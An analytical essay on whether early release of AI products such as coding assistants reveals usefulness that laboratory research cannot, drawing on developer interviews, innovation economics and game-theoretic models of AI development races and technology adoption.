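# Does early deployment of AI products reveal what makes a capability useful in ways research alone cannot?

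## The claim, who makes it, and what would make it true

Several leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) hold that they learn what makes a system useful when people outside the laboratory use it, and that they cannot learn the same thing from laboratory tests. This view leads to a practice that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls iterative deployment, in which a company releases successive systems in steps and uses what it learns from each one to shape the next. Critics answer that release draws companies into a race in which each ships sooner or tests less because its rivals are shipping. They also argue that developers could get much of the same knowledge more safely.

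The standard example is the coding assistant, a program that uses a language model to write and change software. Developers usually test such a model on a set of programming problems with automatic checks and report the share for which its code passes. Suppose a model scores well, and an engineer asks it to repair a fault in her company's billing system. The repair passes every check, but she rejects it because the model has rewritten files she had not asked it to touch, and reading the changes closely enough to trust them would take longer than writing the repair herself. The test could not record either objection because nobody involved in it had to work with the code afterwards.

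In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded the research company Safe Superintelligence, described a cruder failure to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. A user points out a bug, and the model fixes it but introduces another. When the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first. Sutskever found this hard to reconcile with the same models' results on hard tests. Newer models may do this less often, and a tester who has heard of the problem can write a test for it. The engineer's objections are harder to turn into a test because they depend on her codebase and on what her time is worth.

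### Capability, usefulness and the steps of deployment

Capability is what a system can do when tested under suitable conditions. Usefulness is how much the system improves the results of people doing their own work, after accounting for everything that using it requires, including time spent checking and correcting its output. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, measure capability and let developers compare systems.

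A system can become a good deal more capable without becoming much more useful. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave two examples in *We are near the end of the exponential*, a February 2026 conversation with Patel. He said that making a chatbot smarter no longer helps the average consumer very much. He also recalled that scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, had climbed from about 15% to between 65 and 70% in little over a year, but he said computer use was still one of the things holding deployment back because the models were not reliable enough. Patel said that language models did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of picking the best clips from a transcript, and that he still hired people to do it.

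The same conversation shows how a proxy measure that is easy to record can take the place of usefulness. Amodei told Patel that AI was writing 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic and at many of its customers, as he had predicted, but he called this a very weak criterion. He guessed that coding models gave an overall speed-up of 15 to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier.

Deployment means putting a system to work on real tasks, and there are several levels of it. With internal use, only the developer's staff work with the system. With limited access, selected outsiders use it under conditions the developer sets. With general release, anyone who signs up or pays can use it. One model can be deployed at two of these levels at once. Before launching its Astra model in September 2026, OpenAI planned to make the model available but to limit its most advanced cybersecurity functions to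 a group of testers at first.

### Three claims and a test

Arguments for early deployment often run three claims together:

- Use yields information about what makes a system useful.
- Developers cannot get some of that information through research at an acceptable cost.
- To get it, they need an early general release.

Hardly anyone disputes that developers learn something when people use a product and report its problems. The dispute is over whether they could have learned the same thing through research, and how much money and time that would have taken. Even where research would fall short, that alone doesn't justify releasing the system to everyone at once, because the developer might learn what it needs from its own staff or from fifty chosen customers.

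Much also depends on what "research alone" means. If it means only benchmarks, the case for deployment is easy to make, because benchmarks don't include people trying to finish their own work. But research can include people. A developer could pay engineers to use an assistant on their own codebases for six weeks, time their work, log every change they reject and ask them why. The engineer with the billing system would probably have raised both of her objections on the first afternoon. Evidence that benchmarks miss such objections therefore doesn't establish what a study like this would miss.

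The test for each piece of evidence is whether the best study short of release would have found the same thing. That study must be one a developer could run with staff or selected outsiders, in time to act on the answer. A year-long study with a million participants would in effect be a general release. The study must also be one that somebody would have thought to run, since part of the case for release is that users do things nobody planned for.

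OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) reports that answers ChatGPT users had flagged as incorrect were a main source of data for improving GPT-4's accuracy, and that GPT-4 was 40% more likely to produce factual content than its predecessor. The flags did come from people using the product. But the 40% is OpenAI's own figure and covers everything that changed between the two models, so it doesn't show how much the flags contributed. Paid reviewers might also have caught the same errors.

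Amodei made a stronger argument to Patel. Anthropic sells access to its models through an API, which lets outside programmers call a model from their own software. He expects there will always be a need for a thousand people to try the model in a thousand different ways; a hundred of the attempts become companies, ten of those succeed, and two or three turn out to be how people use that generation of models. The numbers are illustrative, and he offered no data for them. If he is roughly right, a researcher would have to guess those two or three uses in advance to get the same result from a study. A developer might still find them without a public release, by giving access to a thousand programmers it chose.

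### The positions of the developers

Amodei says the learning starts inside the company. Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, began as a tool for its own staff, and he told Patel that a company that both builds and uses a model knows what it most needs the model to do, which creates a feedback loop. Patel took this to mean that an engineer's wish influences the training of the next model. Amodei said that was one version of the loop, and the other was ordinary product work, in which programmers use the tool every day and immediately report what is wrong with it. He added that this internal feedback had mattered more in the early days, before millions of outside users began giving feedback too.

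This is an argument for internal use, and it holds only to the extent that the staff resemble the customers. Amodei thought that the many hundreds of users on Anthropic's staff resembled its customers, at least in some ways. He gave this resemblance as the reason Anthropic had launched a coding product and had not started a pharmaceutical company, for which it has none of the resources. A developer that wants to build a tool for hospital nurses employs few nurses, so it would have to take the tool to users outside the company much sooner.

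One exchange between Patel and Amodei illustrates what such feedback can settle. Patel had argued that models would stay of limited use until they could learn on the job, as a new employee does over six months. Amodei answered that unfamiliarity with the codebase does not rank high among the complaints he sees about Claude Code. An outsider could hardly have known that by reasoning about what models lack. Patel replied that programming is a special case, because the codebase serves as a written memory that most other jobs do not have. Both may be right, in which case Anthropic had learned from daily use which weakness matters to programmers, but very little about what matters to anyone else.

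Users can also misjudge their own results. Patel brought up a study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI tools but got less done. Amodei replied that the gain inside Anthropic was unambiguous, and that commercial pressure left the company no time to fool itself. That pressure gives Anthropic a good reason to care whether its tools work, but it doesn't show whether they do. Judging by the study, Anthropic's employees would probably feel faster whether or not they were.

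Thinking Machines Lab, a company whose staff include people who worked on ChatGPT, argues for designing research and products together. It says products let a company learn through deployment, keep its researchers "grounded in reality" and steer them towards the problems with the most impact. It adds that important breakthroughs often come from rethinking the objective rather than optimising an existing metric. On this view, contact with users changes which problems researchers choose and what they try to measure. The company states this as a principle without giving a supporting example, and does not say how wide the deployment has to be.

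OpenAI has made a version of this argument for years, mostly about safety. In June 2020 it began giving access to its models through an API to developers and researchers, a narrower group than the public. About two years later it wrote that this had brought insights it "couldn't have gained without the experience of real-world deployment". The lessons it listed were about misuse more than about what people found useful, and the misuse often took different forms from those the company had feared most. In 2023 OpenAI argued more broadly that there is "a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because nobody can predict all the beneficial uses or abuses of a system, and said it therefore released new systems gradually to a widening group.

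This claim rests on a forecast about how AI develops, which OpenAI sets out in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company once expected artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's, to arrive in a single jump, and it treated its early model GPT-2 with great caution for that reason. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, so it believes the way to make the next one safe and beneficial is to study the current one in use. If the next system differs sharply from the current one, those lessons lose much of their value, and OpenAI concedes that insights from earlier models are not definitive for later ones. It also accepts that growing risks may call for limiting a model's release, for example to trusted users.

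More recent statements put more emphasis on the effect on society. Altman (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief executive in *Our principles*, defends iterative deployment mainly on the ground that society needs time to contend with each new level of capability and work out how to live with it. He only briefly mentions learning from how systems interact with the world. Three months later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited and monitored internal use of a model had exposed unwanted behaviour that the tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI took this as support for iterative deployment. It does support internal use, but the company did not need to give customers the model to find the behaviour.

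By the end of November 2026, OpenAI wanted developers to be required to show sufficient safeguards before passing successive thresholds of capability. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes an essay in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed this. OpenAI had paused the training of its most capable models that autumn and, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), dropped one version of Astra before releasing a later one.

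OpenAI and Anthropic both earn money from the releases they defend. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, interpreted Altman's principles as also serving to justify OpenAI's business decisions. This financial interest is a reason to want evidence from outside the companies, though it does not refute the claim.

Sutskever, if anything, has an interest in rejecting the claim, because his company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion and for now does only research. He told Patel that this keeps it out of the market's "rat race", which forces companies into difficult trade-offs. A product also requires computing power to serve its users, a large staff of engineers and salespeople, and research time for product features. But he also said that the world benefits from seeing powerful AI. An essay about what AI will do may interest its readers, he said, but watching an AI do it is an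 incomparable experience.

Over the previous year, Sutskever had come to place more weight on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance", and he said the change might affect his company's plans. His reason was that people, including most who work on AI, cannot imagine systems that do not exist yet, much as the young cannot imagine being old and frail. Once they see the real thing, he expects rival companies to cooperate on safety and governments to want to act. This is a serious argument for showing AI to the public, but it has little to do with finding out what makes a coding assistant useful, so his change of mind gives little support to the claim that deployment reveals this.

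Patel argued that aeroplanes crash less often than they did decades ago, and bugs in Linux are harder to find, mostly because people used these things, noticed what went wrong and corrected it. Sutskever replied that he would release a system gradually under any plan, and that the open question was what to release first. He described the system he has in mind as something like an eager fifteen-year-old who knows little and learns each job by doing it, so deployment would itself be a period of trial and error. In that case the system itself does the learning, which makes it hard to separate research from deployment. He estimated that such a system was five to twenty years away.

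## The theory of why use reveals what tests miss

The theory behind the developers' claim is older than language models. Economists and management researchers worked it out from jet engines, factory machines and custom chips, after seeing products that ran well in the laboratory fail in customers' hands. Applied to AI, the argument runs in four steps:

1. Whether a system is useful depends on facts about its users' work.
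2. Those facts are costly to move from the users to the developer.
3. Some of the facts do not exist until people have the system and change how they work.
4. A test that a developer writes beforehand therefore cannot contain all of them.

### Usefulness depends on the user's work

Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance* describes PeopleLens, smart glasses that tell children born blind who is around them. The developers combined a leading model for locating people in an image with a face-recognition model that had been more than 90% accurate in earlier tests. The combined system recognised only 10% of people in realistic images, where they did not always face the camera. The team could discover that without users, but it needed users to learn which errors mattered. If the glasses missed a face because they were pointing at somebody's chest, the wearer could look up and the system recovered.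 When the glasses named people who were no longer there, wearers were very confused, so the team had to concentrate on that error, even though a plain accuracy score would have counted the two alike.

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, build this dependence into a definition. They collected 28 cases in which good test scores did not bring real benefit. In one of them, a hospital model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had done well in its maker's own checks but missed 67% of cases in use. They define a system's utility, U, as the change in a person's ability to reach a goal:

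U(u, G, y, D, t) = C_after(u, G, y, D, t) − C_before(u, G, D, t)

Here u is the user, G the goal, y the AI system, D the setting and t the time of measurement. C is a list of measurements, such as the quality of a person's decisions or how much she remembers later, so a person can gain on one and lose on another. The 28 cases can't be used to estimate how common the gap between scores and benefit is, because all of them show it.

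Mondal and Bhardwaj imagine a company deciding whether to give a coding assistant to 5,000 engineers. The vendor reports that the assistant passes 89% of coding tests and that engineers finish tickets 32% faster. But senior engineers, junior engineers, security engineers, managers and the people who use the company's software all want different things from it, and a tool that saves senior engineers an hour could add two hours of work for the security team. Amodei told Patel about more mundane obstacles. A customer may have to change its security permissions or rewrite an old piece of checking software before a tool will work.

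Such facts give no reason to deploy early if the developer can find them out by asking.

### Sticky information

In *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (1994), Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), explained why asking may not be enough. He called information "sticky" when it is expensive to move, and defined its stickiness as the extra spending needed to get it to a particular place in a form that a particular person there can use. The same fact can therefore be stickier for one developer than for another.

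People cannot put into words everything they know how to do. Swimmers, for instance, are probably unaware that they stay afloat partly by never emptying their lungs. Information can also be hard to pass on because the recipient lacks the background to use it or its owner charges for it. There may also be too much of it, because nobody knows in advance which part will matter. Von Hippel cites David Teece's study of 26 projects that moved a technology from one country to another. Passing on the know-how accounted for between 2% and 59% of the total project cost, and 19% on average.

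When the user and the maker both hold sticky information, von Hippel expected the work to go back and forth between them. A Danish bakery developing a frozen cake for a British food chain sent over five generations of samples in three months. The cake was for a kind of social gathering that Danes don't hold, so the bakers could not judge it themselves. Software developers took up rapid prototyping for similar reasons. They give users a rough working version within weeks, let them try it on their own data, and revise it. Both are examples of limited access, since the maker worked with a known customer rather than launching to the public.

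*How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) is the closest study of how use uncovers problems. It examined two machines that a computer manufacturer had built for its own factories. One inspected the dots of solder paste on circuit boards, and the other placed components on the dots. The study covered 27 problems that users met after installation, all serious enough to repair and diagnosed by engineers by the time of the study. Of these, 22 had surprised both users and developers. For each surprise, von Hippel and Tyre worked out what information would have prevented it and where that information was when the engineers designed the machine.

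| Where the missing information was | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In the factory, unknown to the designers | 5 | Some circuit boards were yellow, and the machine's camera could not read them |
| With the designers, who did not use it | 10 | Firm mounds of solder paste pushed components sideways |
| Nowhere yet: users created it by working with the machine | 5 | Operators had to adjust positions constantly, using a command buried deep in a menu |
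| Nowhere yet: people working on other parts of the production process created it | 2 | Engineers thinned a plastic coating, and the machine's laser began to misread the boards |

In the largest group, ten cases, the designers already had the information but did not see that it mattered, so stickiness does not explain these cases. More interviews with factory staff would not have helped, but a better laboratory test might have. For example, the designers knew about the solder paste but used adhesive tape instead, because real solder would have subjected the laboratory to hazardous-materials rules.

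The yellow boards show why it is so hard to know in advance which facts will matter. Factory staff knew that boards varied in colour and would have said so if asked. But they had sent green samples, and colour made no difference until the engineers chose a camera that could not pick out metal patterns against yellow. To rule out every such surprise, a designer would have to check each property of each part against each design she was considering.

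We cannot use the study to estimate what share of all problems testing misses, because it covers only problems that turned up after installation, not those the laboratory caught earlier. It is good evidence that putting a machine to work reveals things its designers missed. But the factories belonged to the company that built the machines, so the study provides no evidence that the users have to be outsiders.

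An unusual amount of the information a coding assistant needs is easy to move. An engineer can copy a codebase in seconds, and Amodei pointed out to Patel that a model can then read it into its context, the text it takes into account when it answers. But the model has the codebase only for that piece of work, and researchers at Anthropic learn nothing from it unless the customer also shares it with them.

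Von Hippel described a similar arrangement in custom chips. Manufacturers used to design each chip themselves and send prototypes back and forth until the customer was satisfied. Later they put their knowledge of chip production into design software, and customers did the designing. This works because the manufacturer's knowledge is the same for every customer, while each customer's needs come up only once. If n customers draw on the same knowledge, the incentive to make it easy to transfer is n times as large. *Economics of Product Development by Users* discusses a drawback, which is that specialists get better at a type of problem by solving it often, and customers who do the work themselves give up some of that skill.

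A coding assistant likewise brings general programming skill to where the local facts are. It can help a company whose business its developer knows nothing about, so the developer needs to learn less about each customer than the theory might suggest. But some information stays sticky. The engineer with the billing system may know that nobody should touch certain files but never have written that down. A bank may refuse to let its code leave the building, which also makes the information stickier under von Hippel's definition.

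### Facts that use creates

In *Inside the Black Box* (1982), the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg gave the name "learning by using" to what people find out by operating a product over a long time. One of his examples was the JT3D, a Pratt & Whitney jet engine. Its maintenance costs rose during its first year in service because of unforeseen design problems. The engine ran too hot for its lubricants, and parts wore out. Costs then fell sharply, typically to 30% of their initial level over a decade.

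Von Hippel attributes the fall in costs to users learning to do the maintenance better. The cost figures alone can't establish that, and Rosenberg's account also includes design faults that crews fixed during maintenance. Either way, the airlines had to run the engines before anyone could make the improvement.

Nemet (2008), in *Innovation for a Low Carbon Economy*, summarises Rosenberg's distinction between learning by doing, in which a producer improves a product through experience of making it, and learning by using, in which customers get more out of a product by changing how they operate it. If most of the gain comes from customers, a product can become much more useful while its developer learns very little. A short test would then understate how useful the product will be, and deployment would create some of the usefulness it is supposed to reveal.

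A coding assistant could easily change how a team works. Suppose that within a month of getting one, engineers are giving it chores they used to skip, and their colleagues have three times as much code to review. Whether the tool helps the team depends on how they cope with the review backlog, which nobody could have observed before the tool arrived. Researchers running a six-week study with paid engineers would probably see the backlog form, but they would miss changes that take a year, such as junior engineers failing to learn skills because the assistant does the work that used to teach them.

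### What a test can contain

The conclusion that no test can contain all these facts applies only to tests written before anyone has used the system. After the first failure with a yellow board, anyone could add yellow boards to the laboratory's samples.

Use and research also depend on each other. Von Hippel's 1994 paper describes an earlier study of field failures. To diagnose faults, engineers travelled two to three hours between the factory and the laboratory, switching sites about twice per problem and up to seven times. They could see a machine fail only in the factory, but the equipment they needed to explain the failure was in the laboratory.

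The theory therefore gives developers a good reason to have some real people use a product before trusting their tests. The number of people needed depends on how rare the problems are. If a problem occurs in a share p of workplaces, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen customers will encounter it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Fifty customers would almost certainly reveal a problem that affects one workplace in ten. They would have a 64% chance of revealing one that affects one in fifty, and only a 5% chance for one in a thousand. These chances are lower if the customers resemble one another. A general release is clearly better at revealing rare problems, though they also matter less to a product's average usefulness unless they do great damage.

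### What a live trial is worth

Even when a live trial would teach a developer something, the lesson may not be enough to justify the trial. The value of information is how much better a person can expect a decision to turn out if they learn something before making it. A worked example with illustrative numbers shows how this applies to deployment.

A developer is considering a change to its coding assistant that has a 1/3 chance of helping users, for a gain of 100, and a 2/3 chance of hurting them, for a loss of 60. These odds are not unusually pessimistic, since companies that test product ideas on live users commonly find that most of them fail to help. Shipping the change without testing it has an expected value of (1/3 × 100) − (2/3 × 60) = −6.7, so the developer does better not to ship it, and gets 0.

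Suppose a laboratory test gives the right answer 70% of the time, whether the change is good or bad, and the developer ships only what passes. The developer then ships a good change with probability 1/3 × 0.7 and a bad one with probability 2/3 × 0.3. The test is worth (0.233 × 100) − (0.2 × 60) = 11.3. A live trial that is right 95% of the time is worth 29.7 by the same calculation.

| Basis for the decision | Expected value |
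|---|---|
| Ship without testing | −6.7 |
| Do not ship | 0 |
| Laboratory test, right 70% of the time | 11.3 |
| Better laboratory test, right 85% of the time | 22.3 |
| Live trial, right 95% of the time | 29.7 |

Deployment adds the difference in value between the live trial and the best test available without it. That difference is 18.3 for the 70% test and only 7.3 for the 85% test. A test that is right with probability a is worth 73.3a − 40, so each extra percentage point of accuracy adds about 0.73. A test that is right less than about 55% of the time is worth nothing, because even a pass would not justify shipping.

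The value of deployment is this difference minus the harm to users, who in two out of three trials get a change that makes their work worse. If that harm is 10, the live trial is worth running when the alternative is the 70% test, but not when it is the 85% test. Deployment is therefore more valuable to a developer that neglects its laboratory tests than to one that has improved them. Sticky information and facts that arise only in use are reasons to expect the laboratory's accuracy to stay low, but a developer can raise it by paying engineers to use the assistant on their own code.

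The developer can also combine the two tests by showing users only the changes that pass the 70% test. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, this is worth 21.6 before subtracting the cost of exposure. That is less than the 29.7 from trying every change on users, because the laboratory test rejects three in ten good changes. But only 43% of changes reach users, so screening first becomes the better policy once exposure costs more than about 14 per trial.

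This argument assumes that the live trial measures what helps users, which it may not. It also leaves out harm to people who never chose the product, and what a developer might learn about that harm from releasing the product.

### Objections to the theory

Users judge a new tool by the habits they already have, so a developer that follows them closely may spend its time on small improvements to a familiar product. *Predicting the Source of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) cites an experiment in which 81% of people who had learned a complicated way to solve a type of puzzle kept using it where a simple one would do, while nobody in the comparison group used it. Von Hippel also pointed out that people comparing cameras before the Polaroid would have had no reason to bring up instant developing. Rosenberg's evidence has a similar limit, since he says his chapter *Learning by using* is mainly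 about minor improvements.

Rosenberg argues that minor improvements determine how much productivity growth a major innovation can bring. Ten years of cheaper maintenance can matter as much to an airline as a new engine. Von Hippel's evidence is mostly about asking people for their opinions, and using a new tool gives them the experience they lacked when asked.

Von Hippel's own remedy, proposed in *Lead Users* (1986), was for market researchers to consult people who face a need months or years before most of the market does and who stand to gain a great deal from a solution. He and Glen Urban tested the idea on software for designing circuit boards. They surveyed 136 users and found a group of 38 who were ahead of the rest in packing components closely together. Of these, 87% had built their own design systems, compared with 1% of the others. Experts from five firms in the leading group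 then specified the best system they could, using only features that at least one of them had already built.

Von Hippel and Urban described this system to other users alongside three alternatives, including the best commercial product. Of the 71 who gave usable responses, 79% preferred the lead users' system and 5% preferred the best commercial product. Respondents still preferred the lead users' system when it was priced at twice as much as that product. However, they were judging a one-page description, and fewer than half of the people sent the questionnaire gave usable responses. The study shows that lead users can propose a system other users want, but not that the system would help those users once they had it.

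For AI developers, this is a good argument for limited access, because five well-chosen firms produced a better idea than a survey of ordinary users was likely to. But von Hippel and Urban first needed experts in a field with decades of history to tell them which trend to look for. Amodei's case for letting a thousand programmers experiment is strongest where nobody yet knows the trend.

Another objection is that information about use becomes outdated as models change. Amodei told Patel that a product form, such as a chatbot, probably makes sense only for a certain range of model capabilities. He said such products are always at risk of becoming irrelevant because people keep finding uses that were impossible a few months before. If he is right, much of what a company learned from watching people chat with a model in 2023 has little bearing on an agent that works alone for hours.

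How quickly a lesson expires depends on what it is about. A complaint that the model brings back old bugs stops being useful when the next model no longer does so. The fact that a bank's auditors want a named person to approve every change will probably outlast several models. In the worked example, if a new model will replace the current one in half the expected time, the gains and losses from the change halve, and the advantage of the live trial over the 70% test falls from 18.3 to 9.2. The harm from exposing users to the trial stays the same, so if that harm is 10, the trial is no longer worth running. This weakens the case for releasing a system early to prepare for much later ones more than it weakens the case for keeping a current product in use and correcting it as complaints come in.

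The hardest objection to answer seems to be that developers may learn what sells and mistake it for what helps. Sales can be a fair guide when a product's buyers are also its users, as was mostly true of the circuit-board software. But large companies buy AI differently. Amodei told Patel that a company's leaders may decide a coding tool is worth $50 million, and then have to explain to people two levels below them how 3,000 developers will start using it. Such a sale reflects what the leaders expected before most of the developers had tried the tool.

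Even users who choose a tool for themselves may like it for the wrong reasons. Mondal and Bhardwaj point to educational systems that help students finish tasks but often fail to improve what they remember later. A company that watched its usage figures would see satisfied students coming back. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring users' results over time, separately for different kinds of user, including how well they do without the system after using it for a while. They illustrate this with an invented company, so they have not shown that it works in practice. Having millions of users makes such measurements easier, but the developer still has to decide to make them, and the results could make its product look worse than its sales do.

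## Models of how release can speed a race

A developer with no competitors could decide on a live trial by comparing what it would learn with the harm to its users. A developer with competitors also has to consider how they will respond. If they ship sooner or test less, the release may harm people who never used the product. Economists and AI safety researchers have built mathematical models of such races. These models help show which assumptions lead to danger, but the probabilities they produce depend on numbers chosen for illustration.

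### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The race has four steps:

1. Chance gives each team a strength c (the report's word is "capability") between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
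3. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

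Suppose that all the teams know each other's strengths, and that the strongest leads the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, and winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore gains by undercutting whenever s is greater than Δ/e. The leader cuts its safety just far enough to remove that temptation:

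s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

When two teams have an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead sets its safety at 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20%. If the leader is only 0.1 ahead and sets its safety at 0.9, its rival can win by dropping just below 0.8. The leader then has to cut its own safety, and the two keep undercutting each other until the leader reaches 0.1, where its rival could not win even with no precautions. The chance of disaster is then 90%. With an enmity of 0.5, the small lead still gives an 80% chance of disaster, but the large lead allows complete safety.

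Nobody sells anything in this race before it ends. A release can therefore affect the outcome only through what it tells the other teams.

### What a release tells rivals

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own strength and for teams that know nobody's, including their own. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | µ = 2, e = 1 | µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 |
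|---|---|---|
| Nobody's strength | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A high µ means that strength matters more to winning than cutting corners does. In the left-hand column, the more the teams know, the greater the danger. In the right-hand column, ignorance is still safest, but teams that know everyone's strength are safer than teams that know only their own.

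If releases reveal how strong each developer is, they move the race from the middle row to the bottom one. But those figures are averages over all possible leads, and the risk in a given race depends on how close the rivals are. With µ = 2 and e = 1, a team of strength 1.5 that knows only its own position chooses safety of 0.75, which leaves a 25% chance of disaster. If both teams then launch products that reveal their strengths, the leader cuts its safety to 0.1 if the rival's strength is 1.4, but can choose complete safety if it is 0.3.

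In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager model states racing to adopt a dangerous military technology. The states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but may compete harder when they discover they are close. Public knowledge of where each state stands can also correct a state's false belief that it is behind, which might otherwise make it rush.

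A product shows rivals only what its developer chose to ship, which may be months behind what the developer has in the laboratory, and they could learn much the same from a published benchmark score. A developer that gives fifty customers access under a confidentiality agreement would probably reveal less than one that launches to the public, and would still hear the customers' complaints.

The teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model choose their level of safety once, so none of them can reward another for holding back. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Amodei said he would prefer that all developers slow down together, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The economists Fudenberg and Koh quote him in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which models firms that can respond to each other. In their model, each of two firms keeps advancing until it decides to stop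 for good, and the chance of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where the percentage gain in profit from slightly more development no longer exceeds the added chance of disaster. A firm is willing to stop there because its rival will see it and then prefer to stop too. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, a firm that stops falls behind while its rival continues unaware. Racing forever can then be an equilibrium, in which disaster is eventually certain.

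The two models seem to disagree about openness because in one, teams learn how strong their rivals are, and in the other, they learn whether a rival has stopped. A product launch is decent evidence of a company's strength but poor evidence of whether it has stopped, since it can sell last year's model while it trains the next. Fudenberg and Koh also find that if each firm suspects its rival may never stop, faster news about stopping can lead both to wait for the other to stop first, though fast enough news makes stopping sustainable again.

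### Adoption when the harm is uncertain

Two economic models omit rivalry between developers and address how quickly society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

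Society becomes more hopeful with every quiet year. If µ is now the believed probability that the technology will cause a disaster, and λ is the rate at which such a disaster would arrive, then

dµ/dt = −λµ(1 − µ)

In the paper's illustration, µ starts at 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, arrives after 20 years on average. By the formula, µ falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40. A disaster would leave half of the sectors that have switched stuck and cause damage of one to five times a sector's output. The best path then reaches full adoption in about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and in almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefit lies far in the future.

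The model favours caution because some sectors may be unable to switch back to the old technology. If every sector could switch back, the model's rule would be to adopt the new technology as soon as it produced more than the old one. Acemoglu and Lensman give the use of chatbots in secondary schools as an example of a change that may be impossible to reverse. The case for waiting also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. They defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they accept that society might learn something from early use and that this might justify experiments in a few sectors.

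*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes the opposite assumption about learning, that people discover harm only through use. In its two-period model, if the technology is harmful, the chance that anyone notices in the first period equals the share of the economy using it.

Suppose full use brings a benefit of 10 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 30 per period. The chance that it is harmful is 35%, and values in the second period count for 0.9 as much as those in the first. Full use in the first period has an expected value of 10 − (0.35 × 30) = −0.5, so nobody should adopt the technology if they can't learn from using it. But full use also reveals whether the technology is harmful. If society can withdraw a harmful technology, it will use the technology in the second period only if it is harmless, which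 adds 0.9 × 0.65 × 10 = 5.85. Immediate full adoption is then worth −0.5 + 5.85 = 5.35. If society can't withdraw the technology, the expected loss repeats in the second period, and full adoption is worth −0.5 − (0.9 × 0.5) = −0.95.

| What society does in the first period | Value if it can undo adoption | Value if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| No use, and no other way to learn | 0 | 0 |
| Full use | 5.35 | −0.95 |
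| 46% use, with a 46% chance of noticing harm | 2.22 | 0.89 |
| No use, but a laboratory has a 70% chance of noticing harm | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| 5% use, with a 90% chance of noticing harm | 5.20 | 4.91 |

With these numbers, full use is better than learning in the laboratory if society can undo adoption, and much worse if it can't. If adoption is irreversible and society can learn only through use, the best choice is to start with about 46% of the economy. In general, Gans finds that the prospect of learning through irreversible use should make an optimist slow down, but may lead a pessimist, who would otherwise not adopt at all, to try some adoption.

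The bottom row of the table drops Gans's assumption that the chance of noticing harm rises in proportion to use. If a small trial catches most harms, it is worth nearly as much as a full launch when adoption is reversible and far more when it isn't. Gans's argument for fast, wide adoption is therefore strongest for harms that are rare or that appear only once a whole society has changed its habits. A fault that affects one workplace in ten would show up long before adoption was that wide.

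Gans says that laboratory testing works best when what is being tested behaves the same way outside the lab, as with drugs or building materials. Testing is harder when people change their behaviour in response to what is being tested. He gives the example of schools, where AI might demotivate students by making their work harder to assess but later give them new ways to learn.

In both models, the benefits are known and the harm is uncertain. The developers' claim is largely about uncertain benefits, but it still matters whether a release can be reversed. A team can uninstall a coding assistant that wastes its time, so it loses little by trying one to find out whether it helps. But a developer that has published an AI model for anyone to download cannot take back the copies.

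Gans also assumes a single planner who wants what is best for society and scales the technology back when the evidence is bad. A company earning money from a product may be slower to scale it back. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage, and the first sectors to adopt it may be those where it does the most harm to others. One remedy Acemoglu and Lensman consider is to bar the riskiest sectors from using the technology until a disaster looks less likely.

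### Money, imitation and training

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman leave out the income that developers earn during the race. *To regulate or not* (2019) and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) include it. In their models, teams sell products in every round and share the market in proportion to their speed. A careless team moves faster and avoids the cost of precautions, but it earns nothing from its product if its carelessness is discovered.

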